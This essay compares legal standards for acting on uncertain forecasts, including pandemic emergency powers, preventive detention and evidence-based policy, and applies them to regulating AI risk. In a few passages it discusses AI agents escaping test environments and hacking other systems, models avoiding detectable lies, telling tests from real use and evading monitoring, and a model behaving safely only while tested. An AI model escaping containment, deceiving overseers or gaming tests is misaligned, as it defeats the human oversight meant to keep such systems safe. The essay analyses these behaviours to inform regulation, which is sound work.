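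She should also ask both sides the questions. AI companies test their own products, and Carlsmith admits that the people he discusses AI risk with are mostly friends and colleagues who already worry about it. Outside checks seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined a pilot sample of ten papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim.

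### How much evidence to wait for

Unlike a judge, a regulator can be given the power to make developers produce evidence before anyone sues. It still has to decide what to do until that evidence is available. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

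Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), argue that evidence should guide policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They favour testing before release, more transparency from developers, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of calls for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that a very high standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used similar language to delay regulation. They propose that regulation should aim first to find evidence, and they list 15 ways to do so.

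Both groups would therefore have governments collect much the same information now. They differ more over how much evidence a government should demand before it acts on a risk nobody has yet measured well. The history of tobacco shows that companies can use calls for evidence to delay regulation, but it does not show that a particular fear about AI is correct. No evidence that AI will cause extinction is comparable to the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

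The case against a high standard is strongest where developers control the evidence. If a regulator can act only on proof, and a company has no duty to look for it, the company has an incentive not to look. A legislature could remove that incentive by letting the regulator assume the worst about any step in the causal argument that a developer could test but refuses to. This presumption should not extend to questions no company can test, such as whether humanity could recover from losing control.

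### What the 2026 incidents support

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported that December. Carlsmith had already called such events warning shots. He wrote that if early agents escaped contained environments or gained unauthorised access to resources, this would be important evidence about how well training prevents power-seeking.

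The incidents strongly support part of his first step, because they show that AI agents can now plan and carry out intrusions their developers did not intend. They are also evidence that safe systems are hard to build, since current methods do not reliably keep agents within their limits. But they do not show that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, because better containment and training might fix the problem with little extra effort.

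It is less clear whether these agents were seeking power. An agent may break into a computer only because that is the quickest way to finish its task. Researchers could test this by changing the task so that breaking in no longer helps, and seeing whether the agent still does it.

The later steps are still uncertain. Nothing in the disclosures approaches a trillion dollars of damage or a permanent loss of human control, and no incident could settle whether such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, because that is partly a question of values. If the first three steps were certain and Carlsmith's other credences stayed the same, his estimate would rise from 5% to about 25%. Someone who accepted all of this but put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 1% instead of 40% would get only 0.6%.

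A year without further incidents would be hard to interpret. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect, so penalising lying may only teach a model to avoid lies that get caught. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. But if escapes are evidence for the argument, their absence must be at least weak evidence against it. Anyone who asks the state to restrict AI on the basis of such an argument should say beforehand which results would lower their estimate.

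The incidents already justify rules aimed at the steps in the causal argument that they support, such as requirements for secure test environments and prompt reporting of escapes. Even people who think extinction very unlikely can accept such rules, as they can the disclosure duty. A ban also needs evidence for the later steps, and waiting for an incident to provide it could mean waiting for the disaster. A regulator could get some of that evidence from drills in which a company must find and shut down an agent released into a sealed copy of its network. If companies kept failing these drills with agents no more capable than those already in use, the case for a halt would be much stronger.

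## Pandemic emergency powers

In an epidemic, a government may have to close businesses and confine people to their homes before anyone knows how many would otherwise die. Courts have reviewed such measures for more than a century, and their rulings are the best guide to how good a forecast must be to justify restricting liberty.

### Jacobson and rival medical theories

American judges usually start from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). A Massachusetts law let a town's board of health make vaccination compulsory whenever it thought public health or safety required it. In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, the city's board ordered vaccination for everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him $5. He had offered to prove that vaccination did little to stop smallpox and caused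 other diseases, but the trial judge excluded his evidence.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan accepted that some doctors shared Jacobson's view, but held that the legislature, not a judge or jury, had to choose between the rival theories. A court could strike down a health law only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly invaded constitutional rights. Harlan also allowed courts to stop officials who acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what safety required.

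Under this test a state does not have to prove its forecast. Harlan quoted a New York judgment that a legislature may act on a common belief even though science may later prove it wrong. But the case supports acting on an untested probability estimate less strongly than that passage suggests. Smallpox was already in Cambridge, and Harlan relied on many countries' experience with vaccination. The burden was also light. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2020), in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, pointed out that Jacobson could have taken the vaccine, paid a fine worth about $140 today, or shown that he qualified for an exemption.

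### The Siracusa Principles

International human rights standards are stricter, at least on paper. The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1985) interpret the main treaty on civil and political rights. They are guidance and do not bind states as a treaty does, though Friedman and Gostin, in *Human Rights Principles in Public Health Emergencies*, describe them as the chief international instrument in the area. (Gostin helped to draft them.)

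A state may limit some rights to deal with a serious threat to health. The limit must meet a pressing need, be proportionate to its aim, and restrict people no more than that aim requires. The state bears the burden of justifying it.

The principles require more of a state that wants to suspend its treaty obligations in an emergency. The danger must threaten the life of the nation. The government must tell the other parties to the treaty what it is suspending, why and for how long, and must end the suspension as soon as it can. The legislature must review the need for the measures promptly and at intervals. The danger must also be actual or imminent, so officials may not impose a measure "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger".

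Covid-19 met that last condition in the spring of 2020, when people were already dying, but a forecast that some future AI system will escape control by 2100 would not meet it. However, the condition applies when a state suspends rights, and a state could require AI developers to hold a licence without doing so. The treaty protects individuals, so an engineer could invoke it more easily than her company.

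### From South Bay to the Brooklyn diocese

In May 2020, California limited attendance at religious services to 25% of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. A church asked the Supreme Court to block the limit, and the Court refused, five to four. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials must have especially broad latitude when they act under medical and scientific uncertainty, and that unelected judges lack the expertise to second-guess them. No other justice joined his opinion, but *The Essential Free Exercise Clause* (Blackman, 2021) reports that more than 100 judges relied on it within six months.

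Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent did not dispute the danger of the virus, but asked why California capped attendance at worship services and not at supermarkets, factories and offices, when the church had agreed to follow the same distancing rules. Roberts thought concerts and lectures, which California restricted at least as severely, were a better comparison because their audiences also sit close together for a long time.

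Kavanaugh's approach prevailed in November. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, had limited religious services to 10 people in "red" zones and 25 in "orange" ones. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court blocked these limits. Because the rules treated worship more harshly than comparable secular activities, the majority applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The majority accepted that slowing the virus was a compelling interest but found that the limits were not narrowly tailored. A large store in Brooklyn could admit hundreds of shoppers. Almost all of the 26 affected churches could seat at least 500 people, and the diocese had had no outbreak since they reopened. The majority acknowledged that judges are not public health experts, but held that they still had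 a duty to examine seriously whether such a drastic measure was needed.

Gorsuch wrote that any case for deference based on the newness of the disease had expired by the end of 2020. The principle is sensible, but it probably did not decide the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had provided the fifth vote for upholding California's rules, and the four dissenters from May were all in the new majority. The Regulatory Review's *Religious Freedom or Pandemic Safety?* (2021) reports that some commentators thought Barrett's replacement of Ginsburg explained the different outcome.

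The stricter review also depended on the US Constitution's special protection for religion. If an AI company objected to an order on ordinary commercial grounds, courts would apply a test much closer to the one under which Jacobson lost.

### The German margin of prediction

Germany's constitutional court went further in explaining how a legislature may act on an uncertain forecast. In April 2021 the German parliament passed the "federal emergency brake", a law that automatically imposed restrictions on any district where the seven-day total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three consecutive days. A household could meet only one other person, and people had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. unless they had a reason such as work or a medical emergency. The restrictions lapsed once the district had spent five working days below the threshold, and the scheme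 expired on 30 June.

In *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints against these rules. It said that a state that seriously restricts basic rights may not simply resolve factual doubts against the people it restricts. But the state also has a duty to protect life. When the science is unsettled and the interests at stake are important enough, the court asks only whether the legislature's assessment of the available evidence was "tenable". It judges the legislature's forecast by what could have been known at the time, so a forecast that later proves wrong does not make the law invalid from the start.

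Parliament had strong evidence of danger. On 22 April 2021, German hospitals had 5,049 Covid patients in intensive care, and one study had found that at least 30% of such patients died. Only 6.9% of the population had received two doses of vaccine. Experts disagreed about how the pandemic would develop and what to do, but the judges noted that nobody had produced reliable findings that the danger was minimal. The scientific bodies they consulted all agreed that fewer contacts meant fewer infections, because the virus needs new hosts.

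The court limited this margin of prediction. The longer a measure lasts, the less the legislature may rely on its original forecast if it could have obtained better findings. Parliament therefore has to keep gathering evidence, a job it had given to Germany's public health institute. Extensive curfews are allowed only in extreme danger. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021), the severity of a restriction must also be in proportion to its purpose and chance of success, and short restrictions are generally less severe.

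The test is lenient about p and r, the first two quantities in the threshold formula. A forecast must be tenable but need not be probable, and a measure counts as suitable if it might work. The court relied on the law's exemptions and short duration to keep its burden, C, low. Because the law had already expired, the court left open whether it would have required better data in a longer pandemic.

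### Report 9

British ministers had much less evidence to act on in March 2020. On 16 March, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9. The team simulated how the virus would spread through homes, schools, workplaces and the wider community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, and that 0.9% of those infected would die.

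The evidence for these inputs was thin. According to *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, the fatality estimate came from a preprint by an overlapping group of researchers, who extrapolated from data that included 2,946 deaths in China, six flights from China and a cruise ship.

The team predicted that the virus would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took precautions. With mitigation, such as isolating the sick and protecting the elderly, about 250,000 people would still die in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States. Stricter measures to suppress the epidemic would reduce British deaths to between 5,600 and 48,000, but they would have to be in force for more than two-thirds of the following two years.

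The largest figure follows almost directly from the infection rate and the fatality rate. The model had 81% of the population catching the virus. In a population of 65 million, with 0.9% of those infected dying, that gives about 470,000 deaths, so an error in the fatality rate would change the total by the same proportion. *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* gives the team's range as 410,000 to 550,000. That range came from varying how infectious the virus was while keeping the fatality rate fixed, so it does not include uncertainty about the fatality rate.

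The British government's page for Report 9 confirms that the modelling informed policy in the UK and other countries. It was mainly used to compare strategies. The team found that even mitigation would leave hospitals with far more critically ill patients than they could treat, and that finding did not depend on the exact number of deaths. But the model could not show that suppression was worth the harm it would do. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a paper critical of lockdowns, points out that the team said it did not consider "the ethical or economic implications". The team estimated the harm from the epidemic and how much each strategy would reduce it, and left politicians to weigh those implications.

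The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that people would carry on as normal, which the team itself thought unlikely. Nobody could test it, because the government advised distancing on the day the report came out and imposed a lockdown a week later. The much lower death toll that followed therefore did not refute the projection. Sweden came closest to a test because it avoided a general lockdown that spring, but it banned large gatherings and many Swedes stayed at home voluntarily.

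Imperial scientists later estimated that lockdowns and similar measures had averted 3.1 million deaths in Europe, according to Wighton's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*. This estimate cannot confirm the original forecast either, because it compares recorded deaths with those in another modelled epidemic.

Researchers could soon check the inputs against data. Antibody surveys showed roughly how many people had caught the virus, and so what share of them had died. Hospital admissions showed that it was spreading faster than the team had assumed. Other researchers could also build their own models. In *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand*, Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020) projected about 350,000 deaths in an unmitigated British epidemic. The two groups probably shared much of their early data, so this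 was not fully independent support. But their projections differed by less than a factor of two, whereas estimates of extinction risk from AI differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

### The cost of waiting a week

The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late". It rejects the criticism that they were wrong to impose the lockdown of 23 March 2020, but concludes that they should have imposed it a week earlier. If they had introduced lighter restrictions sooner, while there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

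The inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. That estimate depends on how fast infections were growing during the extra week. If deaths are proportional to the number of infections when a lockdown begins, a 48% reduction implies that infections almost doubled in that week. An earlier lockdown would have prevented about 80% of the deaths if infections were still doubling every three days, but hardly any if voluntary distancing after 16 March had already stopped the growth.

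Critics objected that the inquiry had treated the estimate as a fact. The World Socialist Web Site (2025) quotes the full report as stating that modelling "has established" the reduction. Hallett was more cautious in her accompanying statement, *Module 2 Report*, describing what the evidence "suggests". The epidemiologists Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson called the figure speculative. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that it came from Ferguson's team. The inquiry was therefore judging a decision partly with modelling by scientists who had advised on it. A commentator for UnHerd (2025) complained that the inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed studies of whether lockdowns reduced deaths at all.

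The critics are right about the wording, since no model can establish what would have happened. But they have not shown that the delay was harmless, which would require evidence that infections had stopped growing before the lockdown. The estimate is also narrower than many headlines implied. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry did not suggest the pandemic's total toll of 227,000 deaths would have been lower.

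### Whether critics received a fair hearing

Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton University, argue in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that governments and leading scientists wrongly shut out dissent. Before the pandemic, planners had warned that the evidence for measures such as closures and quarantines was weak and that these measures would do serious harm. In October 2020, three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the old and letting everyone else live normally. Francis Collins, who ran the US National Institutes of Health, privately called the three "fringe" and asked colleagues for a devastating published rebuttal. Macedo and Lee also report that, until vaccines arrived, American states with strict rules had about the same death rates as states with lenient ones.

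Collins himself said in 2023 that public health officials had attached infinite value to saving a life and none to the disruption they caused. If C is set to zero, the threshold probability is also zero, and any forecast of harm will justify any measure that might help. Shutting out people who wanted to discuss the disruption was therefore a serious mistake, even if the forecasts were sound.

The comparison between states is less persuasive. Some of the strictest states were among those the virus hit first, and people in lenient states also stayed at home without orders, so the restrictions could have reduced deaths even though death rates were similar. Defenders of the restrictions can also argue that the declaration offered no workable way to separate the old from everyone else, and that delaying infections saved lives because vaccines were only two months away.

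It is also doubtful that the critics were silenced. The declaration's authors met the US health secretary and appeared widely in the press. In Germany, parliament held expert hearings, and the constitutional court found that people had openly and widely discussed the experts' differing views. Harsh criticism is part of scientific debate, but a public official who tries to discredit dissenters can make others keep quiet. Agreement among experts is poor evidence if some were afraid to disagree. The UK inquiry gave Macedo and Lee some indirect support by recommending that the government's scientific advisory group recruit its experts openly.

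### Expiry dates and renewed review

If an emergency restriction has an expiry date, its supporters must assemble a majority to renew it, and defend it on what people know by then, instead of opponents having to assemble a majority to repeal it. The UK inquiry recommended time limits for emergency powers, along with regular reports on how ministers have used them.

The German law had an expiry date and lifted the restrictions in any district where infections fell below a published number. In New York, by contrast, the governor could reclassify an area without notice, and he changed classifications on eight dates in about five weeks. He had already moved the Brooklyn churches into a more lenient zone when the Supreme Court ruled, but the majority still blocked the old limits because he could reimpose them before anyone could return to court.

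Even when a measure has an expiry date, legislators can renew it out of habit. A legislature can reduce this risk by requiring officials to publish the evidence gathered since the last vote, and by letting the measure lapse if they have none. An expiry date can also end a restriction before a court can judge it. The German court ruled almost five months after the emergency brake had expired, and heard the case because parliament could pass a similar law again.

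### How far this applies to technology developers

A law on AI could easily copy the expiry date, but not the number that triggered the German restrictions. Officials could count infections every day and see within weeks whether they were falling. They also knew from earlier epidemics how respiratory viruses spread. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close AI systems are to escaping human control. A regulator could use a test result as the trigger, such as how often a model evades its monitoring, but would first have to show that the result tracks the danger.

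The German rule about time would also work badly for a halt on AI development. It narrows a legislature's margin only if the legislature could have obtained better findings, and there may be none to obtain about extinction by 2100. A parliament could then rely on its first forecast indefinitely, so a halt would need a fixed end date that applied whether or not anyone had learned more.

Pandemic restrictions fell on almost everyone, including the legislators who voted for them, so voters had a strong reason to demand that they end. A halt to developing a technology would fall directly on a few companies, and most voters would hardly notice the medicines or software they never received. Elections are therefore a weaker check on a needless halt than on a needless curfew, and review by a court or an independent body matters more. A halt is less intrusive, though, since a company forbidden to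 train a model loses much less than someone forbidden to leave home or visit her family.

Kavanaugh's question about the supermarkets is at least as useful when the state singles out one company. If Anthropic was right that the flaw behind the June 2026 order exposed nothing that rival models did not also expose, the Commerce Department needed a reason for restricting only one developer. The department withdrew the order but could reimpose it, so Anthropic was in much the same position as the Brooklyn churches after the governor changed their zone.

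## Preventive detention

Preventive detention confines a person because officials predict that he will harm others. Unlike a quarantine, which normally ends with the outbreak, it can last for the rest of the person's life. Most legal systems allow it in a few settings, such as secure hospitals, jails for defendants awaiting trial, and institutions for people who have finished a sentence for violent or sexual crimes. Courts have had to decide how sure a state must be of its prediction, and researchers have measured how often such predictions are right by following released patients and prisoners.

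### Addington and the standard of proof

In December 1975, Texas police arrested Frank Addington for threatening to assault his mother, and she asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous. Two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous, citing his threats against his parents and his attacks on people in hospital.

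Addington's appeal was about the standard of proof, the degree of certainty a legal decision-maker must reach. In an ordinary American lawsuit over money, the claimant must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. "Clear and convincing evidence" lies between the two. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance was enough to commit Addington, while he wanted the criminal standard. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required at least clear and convincing evidence.

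Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that a preponderance standard splits the risk of error about equally between the two sides, which is unfair when a mistake would hurt the patient far more than the state. But he thought the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt was too strict, because doctors and relatives would go on observing the patient and could correct a mistake, and because a seriously ill person gains little from going free untreated. He also doubted that a state could ever meet that standard in showing that somebody was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain.

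*Clear but Unconvincing*, a critique of the decision, argues that the Court should have required the criminal standard. Burger's argument from uncertainty is weak. If psychiatrists are often wrong, a state that relies on them will detain more people by mistake, which is a reason to require more proof. His point about correcting mistakes is better, provided someone reviews each case.

### Being sure of a 30% risk

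A standard of proof sets how sure a court must be, but not how large the risk must be. Suppose researchers have followed 10,000 people with the same history and test score as a particular man, and 3,000 of them committed a violent crime within five years. A court that accepts the comparison can be almost certain that he poses a risk of about 30%, although he will probably harm nobody. If a psychiatrist instead puts his risk at 60% after an hour's conversation, the court may doubt that it is even 20%.

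A detention law therefore has to set both how large the risk must be and how firmly the state must prove it. The Court in *Addington* set only the standard of proof and left the states to define who was dangerous enough to commit. A 1994 Kansas law required a jury to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a sexual offender was "likely" to offend again. Burger's doubt does not account for this kind of requirement. A state can sometimes prove beyond reasonable doubt that a man is likely to attack someone, even though it can hardly prove that he will. The Kansas law did not put a number on "likely", so jurors could agree on the verdict while one had a 20% risk in mind and another 60%.

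A legislature could use the same structure for AI, for example by letting a regulator halt a project on clear and convincing evidence that it carries at least a 1% chance of catastrophe. An expert's estimate of 10% would not meet that test unless the evidence also gave good reason to rule out figures below 1%. The regulator would not have to prove that AI will kill us, so the lack of such proof would not be a valid objection. It would still have to show that the risk is at least 1%, and arguing that a 1% risk is too high does not show that.

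### Salerno and the identified threat

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 lets federal judges jail defendants before trial to prevent crimes they might commit if released. Prosecutors used it against Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro, whom they called the boss and a captain of the Genovese crime family. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three, holding that such detention was regulation and not punishment. The Court said a judge may jail an arrestee who presents "an identified and articulable threat" to a person or the community.

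The majority relied heavily on the Act's safeguards. The Act covers only defendants facing certain serious charges, and prosecutors must show probable cause that the defendant committed the crime. At a prompt hearing, they must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. The defendant may have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. A judge who orders detention must give written reasons, and the defendant can appeal immediately. Another law limits the wait for trial.

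The trial judge had given a causal argument. The family's illegal businesses needed constant attention, its leaders had a strong incentive to keep them going after an arrest, and the leaders ran these businesses by threats, beatings and murder. A defence lawyer could attack any of these steps, for example by showing that his client had lost control of the businesses.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, pointed out that the government had since agreed to release Cafaro, who had become an informant. Either officials had never thought him as dangerous as they claimed, or they accepted the danger once he was useful to them. Either possibility is a good reason to let an independent judge test the government's prediction.

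### When dangerousness is not enough

Leroy Hendricks had sexually abused children repeatedly since the 1950s. He said he could not control the urge under stress, and that the only sure way to stop him was "to die". In 1994, as he approached release after nearly ten years in prison, Kansas used its new law to detain him as a "sexually violent predator". In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his detention by five votes to four. It held that dangerousness, "standing alone, is ordinarily not a sufficient ground" for indefinite commitment. The state must prove something further, such as a mental abnormality that makes it hard for the person to control himself.

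Kansas then tried to detain Michael Crane, who had exposed himself to one woman and threatened to rape another. The state's experts agreed that his disorder did not leave him unable to control his behaviour. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state must offer "proof of serious difficulty in controlling behavior" but need not show a total lack of control. Without this requirement, states could use civil commitment against ordinary repeat offenders. Justice Stephen Breyer cited an estimate that 40–60% of male prisoners meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, one of Crane's two diagnoses.

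One justification for the requirement is that a person who can control himself can also respond to the threat of punishment, so the state should threaten him and leave the choice to him. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that a man with "a will of steel" is still dangerous if he delusionally believes that every woman he meets wants him. This is a real exception, since the threat of punishment will not deter someone who thinks he is doing nothing wrong. *Insane Fear* argues that *Hendricks* had already weakened the older requirement of mental illness, and that courts should now insist on a strict definition of dangerousness and on predictions that deserve high confidence.

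Past conduct can also lower the standard of proof. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court let the District of Columbia commit a man acquitted by reason of insanity of trying to steal a jacket, although the evidence of his insanity met only the preponderance standard. The Court reasoned that his proven criminal act indicated dangerousness and that he could seek release at a hearing within 50 days. The attempted theft was poor evidence of violence, but the principle is sensible because a state needs to rely less on prediction when it has proved what someone did.

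Detention also has to end when the danger does. Under the Kansas law, the court had to review each case every year, and the detainee could ask for release at any time. He went free if the state could no longer meet the original standard of proof. Leaving the burden of proof on the state is better than making him prove he is safe, which is very hard in a locked institution.

### M v. Germany

European judges have been more suspicious of calling such detention civil. In 1986 a German court sentenced a man known as M. to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, with preventive detention to follow. At the time, a first period of preventive detention could last at most ten years. Parliament abolished that limit in 1998, even for people already in detention, and the courts kept M. detained after his ten years ended in 2001.

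The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *M v. Germany* (2009) that keeping M. in preventive detention beyond ten years violated his rights to liberty and to freedom from retroactive punishment. A state may detain someone because of a conviction, but the court that convicted M. could have authorised only ten years of preventive detention. The extra time could not be justified as crime prevention either, because that ground requires a concrete and specific offence, and the fear that M. would offend again was too general. The judges treated his detention as punishment partly because he was held in a wing of an ordinary prison under much the same conditions as other inmates.

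In 2011 Germany's constitutional court struck down the country's rules on preventive detention. It required conditions clearly different from prison, therapy that gives detainees a realistic chance of release, and a review at least once a year.

### Barefoot and the experts who were usually wrong

After a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer, it had to decide whether he would probably commit more violence, a finding that would make him eligible for the death penalty. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him said he would. *Their Futures So Full of Dread* (2024), a critique of the case, cites testimony that there was a "100% chance" of further crimes. The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists could not reliably make such predictions.

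In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to testify about a defendant's future dangerousness. It noted that even the American Psychiatric Association did not claim that psychiatrists were always wrong in such predictions, "only most of the time". Judges and juries already predict behaviour when they decide on bail, sentences and parole, so the majority saw no reason to exclude experts. It trusted cross-examination and opposing witnesses to expose bad predictions.

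The opinion itself cited the psychologist John Monahan's finding that at most one in three predictions of violence by psychiatrists and psychologists was correct. He had reviewed studies of mentally ill people in institutions who had already been violent. Forecasts that are right a third of the time can still be useful. If only a tenth of such patients would become violent, those the experts picked out would be over three times as likely as average to do so. But an expert who tells a jury "100%" when the evidence supports 33% grossly exaggerates the risk.

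The Court's trust in opposing witnesses was misplaced in this case, because Barefoot's side had called no expert at the trial to contradict the psychiatrists. The Court accepted that their testimony had made a death sentence more likely. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. A large AI company could hire experts to challenge a government's forecast, but a small one might, like Barefoot, have no expert on its side.

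### Why most alarms are false

Experts can be wrong about most of the people they call dangerous, even when their methods are fairly good, because serious violence is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people, or 5%, would commit a violent crime if released. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity classifies 80% of each group correctly, so it flags 40 of these 50 people and wrongly flags 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 people it flags, or about 17%, would commit a violent crime.

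The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the whole group that is dangerous:

| Base rate | Share of flagged people who are dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 24% | 56% |
| 50% | 80% |

The same test is much better at clearing people. At a base rate of 5%, only 10 of the 770 people it clears are dangerous, or 1.3%. Although 83% of the people it flags are harmless, detaining them all would be justified under the error-cost formula if releasing a dangerous person were at least 4.75 times as bad as detaining a harmless one. But a judge who hears that the test is "80% accurate" may easily think that a flagged man is 80% likely to be violent.

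### How accurate the tools are now

Psychologists now often use structured tools that score people on factors such as age, past offences and diagnosis. In 2012 the Oxford psychiatrist Seena Fazel and colleagues combined studies of 73 samples, covering nearly 25,000 people in 13 countries. About 24% of them offended over an average of four years. Of those the tools rated as low risk, 91% did not commit violence. Of those rated as likely to commit violence, a median of 41% did, so a state would have had to detain about two of them to prevent one from offending violently. Fazel's team concluded that the tools could "only be used to roughly classify individuals at the group level" (Medical Xpress, 2012).

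Newer reviews have found much the same. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) examined 50 studies of patients leaving secure hospitals. A common measure of accuracy is how often a tool scores a random person who later becomes violent higher than a random person who does not. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the four tools with enough good studies to pool achieved 64–72%. Depending on the study, between 30% and 74% of the people whom tools flagged later committed violence.

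Only one of the 50 studies reported calibration. A court told that a patient has a 30% risk of violence will therefore seldom have evidence that 30% of such patients become violent. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the studies at high risk of bias. Police tools do no better. Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, found an average of 67% on the same measure, and the tools' developers reported better results than independent researchers.

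Abandoning the tools would probably make predictions worse. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) combined 31 studies that directly compared the tools with unaided professional judgment and found that the tools predicted violence better.

The true error rates are uncertain. Nearly all the studies that Ogonah's team reviewed counted only violence that appeared in official records, so some people classed as false alarms had committed violence without being caught. Others may have avoided violence because of treatment or supervision after their release. Researchers also cannot observe what the people still in detention would have done if released, and these people may be the most dangerous.

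### Coercing one person because of what others did

Each of the 190 harmless people in the base-rate example could complain that the state is detaining him because of what other people did. Marshall made a similar objection in *Salerno*. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, often at night, and imposing a curfew on all of them. He thought the majority's reasoning would allow this, and that the result was absurd.

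The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example about past conduct. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid, and nobody knows which ones. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues him for the ticket price. The chance that the spectator did not pay is 50.1%, which seems to satisfy the preponderance standard, yet few people think he should lose. One explanation is that the evidence would be the same if he had paid.

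The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends generalisations by pointing out that all evidence depends on them. We believe an eyewitness because people in her position are usually right. But a lawyer can ask the eyewitness how well she saw the accused, and the accused can respond to her account. An unemployed man under Marshall's curfew would have to stay indoors even if he proved that he had never hurt anyone. Statistics based on a person's own past violence are easier to defend, because that person could have behaved differently.

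*Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* points out that a risk score is useful only if people with the same score are about equally violent in different places. Research suggests this is untrue of sexual offending and may be untrue of other violence. If "high risk" meant a 20% chance of violence in one hospital's study and 50% in another's, a court would not know which figure applied to the man in front of it.

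### Ashworth and Zedner's principles

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the Oxford legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm. But they also presume that each person is harmless, a presumption that a serious violent offence can displace. In their view, the state must then prove that the offender poses a significant risk of serious harm, judging him as an individual and not merely as a member of a group. It should use the least restrictive effective measure. An independent court should make the decision, with regular reviews, and detainees should live in non-punitive conditions and get help to become less dangerous. Under Nozick's argument for compensation, the state would also pay detainees for what they lose.

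Some critics would say that this protects dangerous people at the expense of their victims. In a 1981 British report, Jean Floud and Warren Young described detaining a proven offender as a "just redistribution of risk", because somebody has to bear the danger and the offender has done most to create it. Ashworth and Zedner can largely accept this argument, since they allow a serious offence to displace the presumption. The argument does not support detaining people who have never harmed anyone.

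It is also hard to say what judging someone as an individual means, because every prediction about him relies on what other people did. A reasonable interpretation is that officials must consider everything relevant they know about him and give him a chance to answer it. Under this interpretation, a court could use a risk score as evidence but could not detain him on the score alone.

### How developers differ

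In *Addington*, Burger required more than a preponderance of the evidence because commitment takes away a person's liberty and can stigmatise him. He thought a preponderance was enough for private disputes over money. A halt can take a product from a company but confines no one, so the company has a weaker claim to the higher standard than Addington had.

A developer can also reduce the hazard. Under the Bail Reform Act, a judge may detain a defendant only if no conditions of release would make the public reasonably safe. Likewise, a regulator should halt a project only if better containment, outside testing or limits on who may use the system would not be enough. The developer can let outsiders attack its safeguards to try to prove that such conditions work, but a model that detects a test may behave safely only during the test.

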